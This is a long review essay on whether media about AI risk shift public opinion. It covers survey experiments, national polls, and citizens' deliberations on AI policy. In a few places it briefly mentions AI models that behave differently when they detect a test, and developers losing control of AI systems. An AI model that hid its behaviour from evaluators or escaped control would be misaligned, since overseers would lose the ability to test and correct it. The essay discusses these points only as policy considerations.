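The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing each at a 5% error rate would produce three or four positive results on average. The fall in the second experiment may be one of these false positives. The third experiment is more precise, and its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely, at least straight after reading headlines. The paper concludes that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a little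 weaker than its title.

However, ratings may not capture what the critics are worried about. A person can rate extinction and biased hiring software as equally serious, but she may write to her representative about only one of them. Newspapers also have limited space, and governments have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still unknown. Someone who watches a two-hour film about extinction also has two fewer hours to watch something else, whereas the five headlines in an experiment take little time to read.

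*From catastrophic to concrete*, written by the European think tank CFG with two campaigning organisations, makes a practical version of the objection. It argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as losing jobs. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because a story can raise belief in a catastrophe without making it the problem that people most want to act on.

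### News videos, trusted outlets and longer programmes

Of the six studies, only the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys compared articles with videos. In the first round, videos raised awareness by an average of 4.8 points more than articles did. But the videos contained different arguments from the articles, and several featured famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments on politics and COVID-19, which used the same words in both formats, video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

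The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory repeated its surveys in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. After an item from The Economist, 52% of people ranked AI higher or named it for the first time. The figure was 48% for items from CNN and CNBC and for a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 30% for an article and a video from Fox News.

The non-profit suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in the first four and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox. That is plausible, but with 50 people per item, the difference between 52% and 48% is two people, and even a gap between 48% and 30% could be chance. The Fox video also raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about 8 points, as much as The Economist's item did. Yudkowsky's article raised it the most, by 11 points.

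Participants in the first round said they trusted mainstream outlets more than YouTube channels. That doesn't necessarily put YouTubers at a disadvantage with their own audiences. The researchers picked the videos, so many participants were probably watching a stranger, whereas people who subscribe to a channel have usually decided that they like its host.

Longer articles and videos tended to have larger effects, though the relationship was weak for videos. The two rounds compared only 14 items, which also differed in outlet, speaker and argument, so length may not have been the cause. Awareness was also rising outside the surveys. Before seeing any of the articles or videos, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, compared with 12.3% in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely known. The write-up gives this increase as 178%, but it is 78%.

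The table compares the six studies. "Up" is the share who went up, and "net" is that share minus the share who went down.

| Study | What people saw | People | Comparison | Up | Net | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | One article or video | 500 | None | 40% (ranking of AI) | Not published | +6.8 points |
| AI Impacts, main round | One short argument | 500 | Argument about music | 20% | +5% | +1.3 points |
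| AI Impacts, first round | An argument with counterarguments | 40 | None | 18% | −35% | Not published |
| Kestin and Soares | A live talk and discussion of about an hour | 89 | None | 33% | +26% | +6.4 points |
| Hou and colleagues | 7–8 pages about catastrophe | 97 of 815 | Neutral packets | Not published | Not published | −0.40 of a point on AI's effect on society (five-point scale) |
| Field | A short passage | 87 | WIRED article | Not published | Not published | No significant change |
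| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with introductions | 10,800 | No headlines | Not measured | Not measured | +0.25 to +0.28 on AI's capacity for catastrophe (five-point scale) |

The average estimate of catastrophic risk rose by nearly the same number of percentage points in Georgiadis's surveys (from 13.5% to 20.3%) as at Harvard (from 50.5% to 56.9%). Because the starting points were so different, the first change multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.6 and the second by about 1.3. Georgiadis also asked about extinction within a century, while the Harvard survey included severe disempowerment and set no date. The similar increases therefore don't show that a news item is as persuasive as an hour with an author.

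The studies with the best comparison groups used the least realistic material. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned thousands of participants to groups, but few people form their views of AI by reading five headlines in a row. The Harvard event was much more like a long interview, but it had no comparison group. All six studies measured people's answers soon after exposure, so they can't show how many of the changes lasted.

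Georgiadis's first round came closest to testing popular online media. It included a video by PewDiePie, one of YouTube's best-known creators, titled "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E", and another presented as a last warning from Elon Musk. The round had 50 people for each video and no control group, so its results are weak evidence about long programmes in general. After its second round, the non-profit called for research on podcasts and documentaries.

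Some newer work does assign people to watch videos. An experiment registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* ran in June 2026 with three video conditions, but it mainly measured beliefs about jobs and incomes and support for economic policies, not beliefs about extinction risk. The organisers of the Harvard event put a recording on YouTube, so researchers could test a longer programme simply by randomly assigning strangers to watch either the recording or an hour-long talk on another scientific subject. They could then ask the original questions and add a knowledge test.

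## What national surveys show, and how much media can explain

Americans are more worried about AI than they were five years ago, and more of them now view it negatively than positively. Podcasts and online videos may have contributed, but even a very popular video reaches only a small share of a country's adults. The biggest rise in general worry also came by 2023, before 80,000 Hours released its first long video and before audiences saw *The AI Doc*.

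### Four measures of general worry

Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same broad question about AI nearly every year since 2021. McClain and Park (2026) give each year's results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Three other organisations have asked broad questions more recently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey from March, and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a mostly online one from July and August. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) reports two surveys of almost the same people, taken about four months apart.

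| Survey | Adults | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Earlier negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | The increased use of AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 50% (2025) |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% | 44% (April 2025) |
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 1,036 | AI's effect on society over ten years | 52% | 14% | 44% (September 2025) |
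| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 18% | 42% (February–March 2026) |

All these pollsters chose their participants at random. Many other polls use online panels that anyone can join, and these can be very inaccurate. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, mentions one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

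Much of the variation in the table comes from the answer choices each survey offered. Pew asks whether AI makes people feel "more concerned than excited", the reverse, or both equally, and 37% chose both equally. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm or more good, which pushes people with mixed feelings to pick a side. That may be why its positive share is almost four times Pew's. Roser compared five random-sample surveys with different wordings, and all five found more negative views than positive ones.

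The surveys differ more on when opinion changed. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Yet Quinnipiac and AP-NORC found clear rises over the past year. Someone with mixed feelings who became gloomier could have told Pew they were "equally" concerned and excited both times, but switched from "more good" to "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll. Some of Quinnipiac's rise also came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

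Pew's average stayed flat, but concern also moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

### Jobs, privacy and data centres

People are much more negative about some effects of AI than others. In Annenberg's June–July survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy and data security over ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. In the earlier survey, 57% expected a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports hope about science and worry about jobs.

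The share of people who expect AI to reduce jobs has grown quickly. Pew found that 71% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

People worry less about themselves than about the country. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21%. In AP-NORC's surveys, the share who thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it rose by 8 points, and the share who thought it would hurt the environment rose from 33% to 44%. The share who thought it would hurt them personally stayed at 26%.

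Media could produce this pattern, because people know their own lives firsthand but learn about the rest of the country from others. A man whose job hasn't changed may hear on a podcast that millions of jobs will disappear. But he could also get that idea from a friend who has just lost a job, or he could believe that bad luck happens to other people.

### Is human extinction a public worry?

The answer depends on whether pollsters ask people to react to the idea, compare it with other problems or think of it themselves.

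Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September follow-up to the March poll, asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Among respondents, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser reads the combined 73% as the share who believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" includes a very small one. But it doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe, because someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

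Far fewer people call extinction likely, and very few treat AI as a priority. A poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

About 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Roughly another 2% thought it was likely and did, so about one in 14 voters who thought extinction was likely ranked AI that high. They were therefore hardly more inclined to do so than other voters.

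The same two percentages could arise for several reasons, so it is too harsh to conclude that voters don't care. Some may think extinction is likely in a hundred years but have to pay their rent this week, or may doubt that any politician could prevent it. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement without thinking much about it.

Existential risk also ranks lowest among people's concerns about AI, according to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that works on public awareness of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

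The figures are lower still when people have to think of the danger themselves. In April 2023, 12.3% of the Existential Risk Observatory's online participants named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. Awareness has grown since then.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Another 4% gave a negative view of AI, but Pew had asked for a technology, not an opinion, so this figure doesn't measure how many people were worried.

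A documentary could therefore change one of these measures without changing the others. A viewer who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival might become "very concerned" but still rank AI below the cost of living.

### Researchers are more hopeful, but not about everything

People who work on AI are far more positive about its everyday effects than the public is. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of American adults, while 39% of the experts and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

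The size of the gap between Americans' and AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe depends on which average is used. The Americans in AI Impacts' online poll, who weren't a random sample of the public, gave a mean estimate of 24%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% but a median of 5%.

Experts can sound as worried as everyone else when a question asks only whether they agree. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is close to Quinnipiac's 73%. But a researcher may agree because she thinks a small chance of disaster is worth studying.

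A viewer who moved towards the experts' views would therefore become more hopeful about jobs. She might also think catastrophe less likely, but would still take the danger seriously. If she becomes more worried after a programme, that does not by itself mean she has learned what experts think.

### Worry is higher in rich countries

Two surveys published in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, give very different impressions of world opinion on AI. Pew found pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup found that optimism outweighs concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*), and positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of its 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

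A person can feel good about AI in general and still expect it to destroy jobs. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. Pew and Gallup agree that worry is especially widespread in richer or Western countries.

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Corichi, 2025) reports an earlier Pew survey of 25 countries, in which the median share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 34%. The share was about half in the United States, which was near the top, and also about half in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. English-language podcasts presumably have smaller audiences in Italy, Brazil and Greece than in the United States, so a country can evidently become this worried without a large audience for them.

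Corichi also found that people who used the internet less often were more likely to be concerned. If online videos were the main source of worry, the opposite would be more likely. But older people use the internet less and worry more for many reasons, and comparing people at one point in time can't show why opinions changed.

### What one video could do to a national average

The effect of a programme on average opinion is the share of people it reaches multiplied by how much they change. Suppose 5 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States watch a video, and their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rise by 6 percentage points on average, about as much as at the Harvard event. The change in the national average is:

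**5 million ÷ 270 million × 6 points ≈ 0.11 points**

If the average estimate had been 20%, it would become 20.11%.

Both inputs are on the high side for a single video. AI in Context's first video has more than 10 million views, but these include views from other countries, repeat views and views that ended after a minute. The 6-point shift came from a study with no comparison group. If the shift were 1.3 points, as in AI Impacts' main round, the national average would rise by only 0.02 points.

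Other assumptions would make the effect larger or smaller. Each row below changes one assumption in the original example by an invented amount.

| Change to the example | Rise in the national average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 points |
| Viewers watch several similar programmes and shift by 15 points in total | 0.28 points |
| Each viewer talks to two other people, who shift by 2 points each | 0.19 points |
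| News reports about the video shift another 50 million adults by 1 point | 0.30 points |
| Half the viewers are already convinced and don't shift | 0.06 points |
| Two-thirds of the shift fades | 0.04 points |

If repeated viewing, conversation and news coverage all had these effects, together they would raise the average by about 0.54 points. A 5-point rise would require 225 million adults, or five in six, to shift by 6 points each.

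The polls mostly report the share of people who hold an opinion, not an average probability, which requires a separate calculation. AP-NORC found an 8-point rise in the share of adults who think AI will do more to hurt society, equivalent to about 22 million people. If all 5 million of the video's viewers newly adopted that opinion, the share would rise by 1.9 points, less than a quarter of the actual rise.

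A more realistic effect would be much smaller. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, 44% of respondents already held that opinion. If the 5 million viewers resembled the public, about 2.8 million of them did not yet hold it. If a quarter of those 2.8 million adopted it, the national share would rise by about 0.26 percentage points.

These calculations limit only what a single video can explain. Hundreds of podcasts, films, clips and news reports could together reach most of the population many times over. Some, such as sceptical podcasts and the industry's political advertisements, would push beliefs in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured the total, and adding up each programme's audience would count the same enthusiasts repeatedly.

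National polls can't detect the effect of one video. If people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 30 points, pollsters would need more than a million participants both before and after the video to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.11 points. So a popular film may still have affected its viewers even if polls don't change after its release.

### Other reasons for the rise

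The jump in Pew's series between 2022 and 2023 came when ChatGPT became widely known. People could try AI for themselves, and journalists wrote about it far more. That coverage included interviews with worried researchers, so media may have contributed to the jump. But the product, the news and the interviews arrived together, and yearly figures are too coarse to separate their effects.

In Annenberg's June–July survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid it. Any reassurance from use wasn't strong enough to drive the national trend, because worry grew as use spread. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points.

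Some people may also have become warier of AI from using it. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 53% of respondents said they had come across an AI tool making things up. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI but 58% trusted it little or not at all.

Worry about jobs is a plausible reason for the rise in concern about AI among young people. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%, and the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. But among people aged 50 to 64, expectations of job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, while general concern fell by 9 points. Young people may also have learned to worry about jobs from videos, in which case the jobs and media explanations overlap.

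**Data centres.** Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, but opinion of AI as a whole didn't worsen. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents of new data centres gave electricity costs as a reason, and 64% gave water use.

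Annenberg also compared the answers of the 1,241 people who took both surveys. Among them, the share with negative expectations fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. The combined effect of everything that happened in those months, including podcasts and films, is therefore unlikely to have raised that share by much more than 2 points. Media could still have raised it while something else lowered it.

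In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after public warnings about "rogue" AI agents, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as the 55% in March. The warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on their daily lives, though they may have changed views about human survival, which is closer to the subject of the warnings.

AI has also been improving quickly, and some people may simply be reacting to that. In March, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In October, 64% thought it was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A long interview about AI progress could strengthen these views, but so could using a chatbot again after a six-month break.

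In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were about level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned. A year later, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI may depend on which party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about that ability. Trust in federal agencies shifted in the same way and by much more. AP-NORC found that between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least a moderate amount of trust in what these agencies say about the government rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans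 and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. A film that frightened viewers of both parties equally would not cause such a reversal, though podcasts with partisan audiences might.

The party gap looks larger when pollsters count only people who see AI's risks as very serious than when they count everyone who sees some risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in September. In the Wisconsin survey, 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

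Party loyalty explains who is worried about AI better than it explains how many people are. In Pew's series, Democrats and Republicans switched places on which party was more worried, while the national figure hardly changed. Concern about jobs and the arrival of widely used chatbots fit the timing of the rises better, although no survey here can show how much each cause contributed to a national change.

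### Do podcast listeners and YouTube viewers worry more?

AP-NORC asked about both media use and opinions of AI in its 2026 survey. At least once a day, 31% of adults got information about the government from YouTube or similar sites, and 14% got it from podcasts. Only 12% had a high level of trust in the government information on YouTube or similar sites, and only 10% had that level of trust in the government information on podcasts. But the published results don't compare listeners' opinions of AI with other people's, and the media questions were about government information, not programmes about AI.

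Researchers could make that comparison from the individual answers, but it would be imprecise. About 145 of the 1,036 participants used podcasts daily, so their results would have a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Even a large gap wouldn't show that podcasts had made anyone worry.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than those who felt they knew hardly anything (50% to 31%), and also more likely to be very excited (12% to 3%). Heavy podcast listeners may belong to a group that has strong feelings about AI in both directions, whether or not podcasts produced those feelings.

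### Following the same people around a film's release

A panel study, which questions the same people several times, would be much more informative. Researchers would record people's beliefs, confidence and knowledge before a film came out, then ask again afterwards and find out who had watched it. They could then tell whether viewers had been more worried than other people before seeing the film. No known panel has done this for an AI documentary, but Annenberg kept 93% of its participants from one survey to the next, which shows that it is feasible.

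If a film reached 5 million adults, only about 23 of Annenberg's 1,241 participants would have seen it, too few to detect a modest change in their beliefs. Suppose these viewers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe had a standard deviation of 30 points and were as stable between surveys as Annenberg's answers about AI's impact on the country. The margin of error on their average change would be about 10 points, too large to detect a real shift of 6. A panel of 10,000 would include about 185 viewers, and the margin would be about 4 points.

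Viewers would still differ from non-viewers in ways the first survey had missed. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people who saw the film in a cinema with people who watched it only later, on Netflix. Both groups wanted to see it, so they should be more alike than viewers and the general public. If the cinema audience's estimates rose first and the Netflix audience's rose only after they had watched it, the film would be a more likely cause than the news.

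Researchers could go further by offering a randomly chosen half of the panel a free viewing and a small payment. Suppose 42% of that half watched the film, compared with 2% of the others, and the average estimates of the two halves then differed by 2.4 points. The offer would have led an extra 40% of that half to watch, so the film would have moved those extra viewers' estimates by an average of 2.4 ÷ 0.40, or 6 points. This assumes that the offer affected estimates only by getting people to watch. Another survey six months later would show how much of the change remained.

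## What this means for public deliberation on AI governance

If people overestimate how well they understand AI, politicians might seem entitled to ignore what they want done about it. The argument runs in three steps:

1. People overrate their understanding of AI.
2. Their views on AI policy rest on that understanding.
3. Politicians should therefore give public demands on AI policy little weight.

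There is fairly good evidence that people overrate their understanding of AI. Most daily users in the Rutgers survey said they understood the basics but got about half the statements right, and students who tried to explain ChatGPT lowered their ratings of their own understanding. But people also overrate their understanding of zippers, taxes and pensions, so disqualifying voters on AI for this reason would mean disqualifying them on most of what governments do.

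The case for giving the public less say over AI also depends on someone else judging better. AI researchers know far more than the public, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from below 1% to 99%, and many work for companies with money at stake. No known study has tested whether legislators overrate their own understanding less than voters do.

The claim that policy views rest on understanding is the weakest part of the argument, because it treats all policy views alike.

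### What people want and how to get it

Some policy questions are about values, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should decide. Rutgers University found that 59% of Americans wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who should get a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, about half would keep AI out altogether.

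A poll can count two people as opponents of AI in parole hearings when only one of them misunderstands the technology. One may think a prisoner is owed a decision from somebody who can answer for it. She doesn't need to know what a neural network is to think so, and a course on the subject might not change her mind. Her neighbour may object because he wrongly thinks the system looks prisoners up in a database and will confuse two men with the same name.

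Facts still matter to her view. If an AI system predicted reoffending better than parole boards do, she would have to decide how many extra mistakes she would accept to keep a person in charge. But the decision would still be hers, and an engineer would have no special authority over it.

Questions about means depend much more on how things work than questions about goals do. Someone who wants to reduce AI risk has to choose among policy tools, and each tool works only under certain conditions.

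| Measure | What it does | What a voter would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Makes developers get official permission to train or release certain models | Whether regulators can tell in advance which models are dangerous |
| Audits | Has outside experts check a developer's models and safety work | Whether auditors get enough access, and whether a model behaves differently under test |
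| A pause | Stops developers from training more capable models for a time | Whether rivals at home and abroad would stop too, and what researchers would do with the time |
| Interpretability requirements | Makes developers show why a model behaves as it does | How much of that behaviour anyone can currently explain |

The 59% who want strict regulation have not chosen among these.

### "Explain it before you release it"

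Suppose a government proposes that no company may release an AI model until its developers can explain its behaviour. A voter would need to know quite a lot to judge this proposal, even though it sounds like common sense that nobody should sell a machine they don't understand.

She would need to know what "explain" means. Developers can describe a model's training and its arithmetic, but nobody can fully account for why a large language model gives one answer rather than another. A strict version of the rule would therefore keep every current large model off the market. A loose version would block almost no models, because a company could submit an account that sounds convincing but doesn't match what the model did.

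In the Searchlight survey, 45% of respondents pictured a chatbot as a database. A voter who shares that picture would miss this problem, because she would think that explaining an answer means pointing to the record it came from, which any competent firm could do quickly. She might support the strict rule as a modest paperwork requirement without realising that it was a ban.

She would also need to know whether safety requires an explanation. Good tests might be enough for some models, but an explanation would be most valuable for models that behave better when the situation looks like a test.

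The rule also covers only release, so a company could obey it and still run the unexplained model on its own computers, perhaps to help build the next one. If the voter mainly fears that developers will lose control of an AI system, the rule may not be enough, because that could happen before release.

Even with all this knowledge, she would have to weigh one risk against another. In an invented example, releasing a model now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths. Waiting two years for better explanations would halve that chance, saving 5 expected lives. But hospitals would spend those two years without a tool that saves 20 lives a year, so 40 more people would die. On a simple count of lives, the government should allow the release.

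If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, waiting would save 50 expected lives and lose 40, so counting lives would favour the rule. Changing a disputed estimate can therefore reverse the answer. Two voters who accept the same estimate can still disagree, because one may think that one disaster that kills 10,000 people is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years, or that companies have no right to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

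Public ignorance is therefore a good reason to be wary of a poll showing support for this rule, but not to dismiss the underlying demand that companies show a product is safe before they sell it. An official could meet that demand in another way, for example with outside testing and release in stages.

Officials can also abuse the distinction between values and means by calling an entire technical standard a matter for experts. A standard that defines "safe enough" includes a decision about how much risk other people should bear, so treating it this way takes that decision away from voters.

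### Explaining a policy and holding a milder view of it

If policy views rest on a false sense of understanding, removing that sense should weaken the views. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, using American policies including a flat tax, a higher retirement age and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. In their first experiment, 198 people rated how well they understood six policies, tried to explain how two of them worked, and rated their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

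Their positions also moved towards the middle. Participants rated each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint, 4. Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. This is a small change, as if about one answer in eight had moved one point towards the middle.

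A second experiment compared 47 people who explained how policies would work with 65 who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Explaining again made positions more moderate, but listing reasons didn't. A supporter of a flat tax can give fairness as a reason, but to explain how the tax would work she has to say what it would do to government revenue and to people on different incomes, and she may get stuck.

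In the third experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among people with the strongest initial views, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained. Fernbach and colleagues conclude that explaining reduced donations. But no group did neither task, so listing reasons may have increased donations instead.

Larger studies did not find the moderating effect. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 306 people and then with 405, and the third with 343. Participants again felt they understood the policies less after explaining them, but their positions became no more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant. A further check tested whether each effect was too small for the original study to have reliably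 detected, and only one could be shown to be that small. Justifying a belief did strengthen it, which makes the other reading of the donation result more plausible.

Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that among 5,139 people in Hong Kong, positions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy. The original American study had found the reverse. The issues in the Hong Kong study were more controversial, and the city had recently been through a political conflict, so people may have had firmer views to defend.

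In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, Humiston (2023), a master's student at MIT, expected that people who had just discovered how little they understood a policy would be more open to a good argument about it. As in earlier studies, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, this time in a much larger sample. But they then changed their position less in response to an argument than people who hadn't tried to explain it. The failure may have made them defensive, or they may have stopped trusting themselves to judge a new argument.

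The larger studies count against the second step of the argument from ignorance. If people held their policy views because they felt they understood the mechanism, those views should have softened when that feeling weakened. The views probably rest on other things, such as values, party loyalty or trust in whoever proposed the policy. For the rule on explaining models, a view with no connection to the mechanism is even worse than one based on a feeling of understanding it, but the mechanism was never the main issue in the question of who should decide on parole.

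Americans have argued about taxes for generations but about licensing AI models for only a few years, so their opinions on licensing may be easier to change. No known study has used the procedure on an AI policy.

### What people think after a weekend of study

A deliberative poll tests more directly whether ignorance distorts public demands. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced material and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Citizens' assemblies and juries are usually smaller, and they write recommendations.

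*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in four countries met online to discuss how chatbots should behave, including whether they should seem human and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against the proposals. Software ran the small-group discussions and prompted quiet people to speak. Each group then agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

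| Country | People | Average score on five knowledge questions | Chose the right definition of how chatbots work | Thought AI had a positive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 30% → 34% | 38% → 37% | 78% → 82% |
| Germany | 402 | 36% → 48% | 44% → 49% | 56% → 61% |
| Spain | 414 | 35% → 45% | 41% → 47% | 66% → 75% |
| United States | 393 | 41% → 50% | 30% → 37% | 50% → 54% |

Most groups learned something, but not much. The briefing materials answered all five questions, yet more than six in ten American participants still couldn't pick the right definition of how a chatbot works. Participants learned most about what "hallucination" means. In Germany, the share who answered that question correctly rose from 40% to 60%. On questions with a single right answer, scores tended to rise as "don't know" answers fell, so participants seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more than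 they gave up false beliefs. False beliefs, such as the one about databases, may be harder to change.

The knowledge results cover only participants, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions twice. The results on opinions about the proposals include a comparison group of 1,108 people who answered both surveys without deliberating. This comparison is also imperfect, because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the comparison group finished. In Germany, the two groups already differed on 13 of 36 proposals before the event.

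Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries, even as agreement that chatbots copy biases from their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Many participants tried a chatbot for the first time between the two surveys, so that experience, as well as the briefings, may have made them more positive.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a shift in the same direction among 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who had a more favourable view of AI on average after meeting for four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 177 were willing to attend for four days, equal to about 2.5% of the addresses contacted. The organisers chose the members from this group, weighting the final draw so that the assembly would resemble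 the region's population in age, sex, education and politics.

Arnesen and colleagues ran a deliberation study with a comparison group. Participants supported specific uses of AI in decision-making more after learning about them, according to a summary by Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre on democracy.

These results do not show that informed people stop worrying about AI catastrophe. The Meta forum was about how chatbots should behave, and the Arnesen study was about particular uses of AI. The Swiss group could choose its own subjects, and its proposals dealt with jobs, copyright, education, cybercrime and public oversight, even though 63% of respondents to the original survey had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The group asked politicians to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself, but did not propose a pause.

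The organisers also had interests of their own. Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the four countries. In Switzerland, a professor at the AI centre that organised the assembly gave the first day's expert introduction. One of the final proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with the centre's university as an example of a possible recipient. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people can't easily tell what a speaker who seems fair has left out.

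### The demands that survive

Participants in very different deliberations have asked for people to make the final decisions. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes a jury of 24 people, organised by a platform for patient groups and the health industry, that met from September to December 2024. The jury made 25 recommendations and held that AI in healthcare should always work alongside humans. The Swiss assembly wrote "AI, good servant, bad master" in its preamble and proposed a new federal office for AI and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

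Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum where 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere were partners, while academics and non-profits checked the briefings for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial uses, but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

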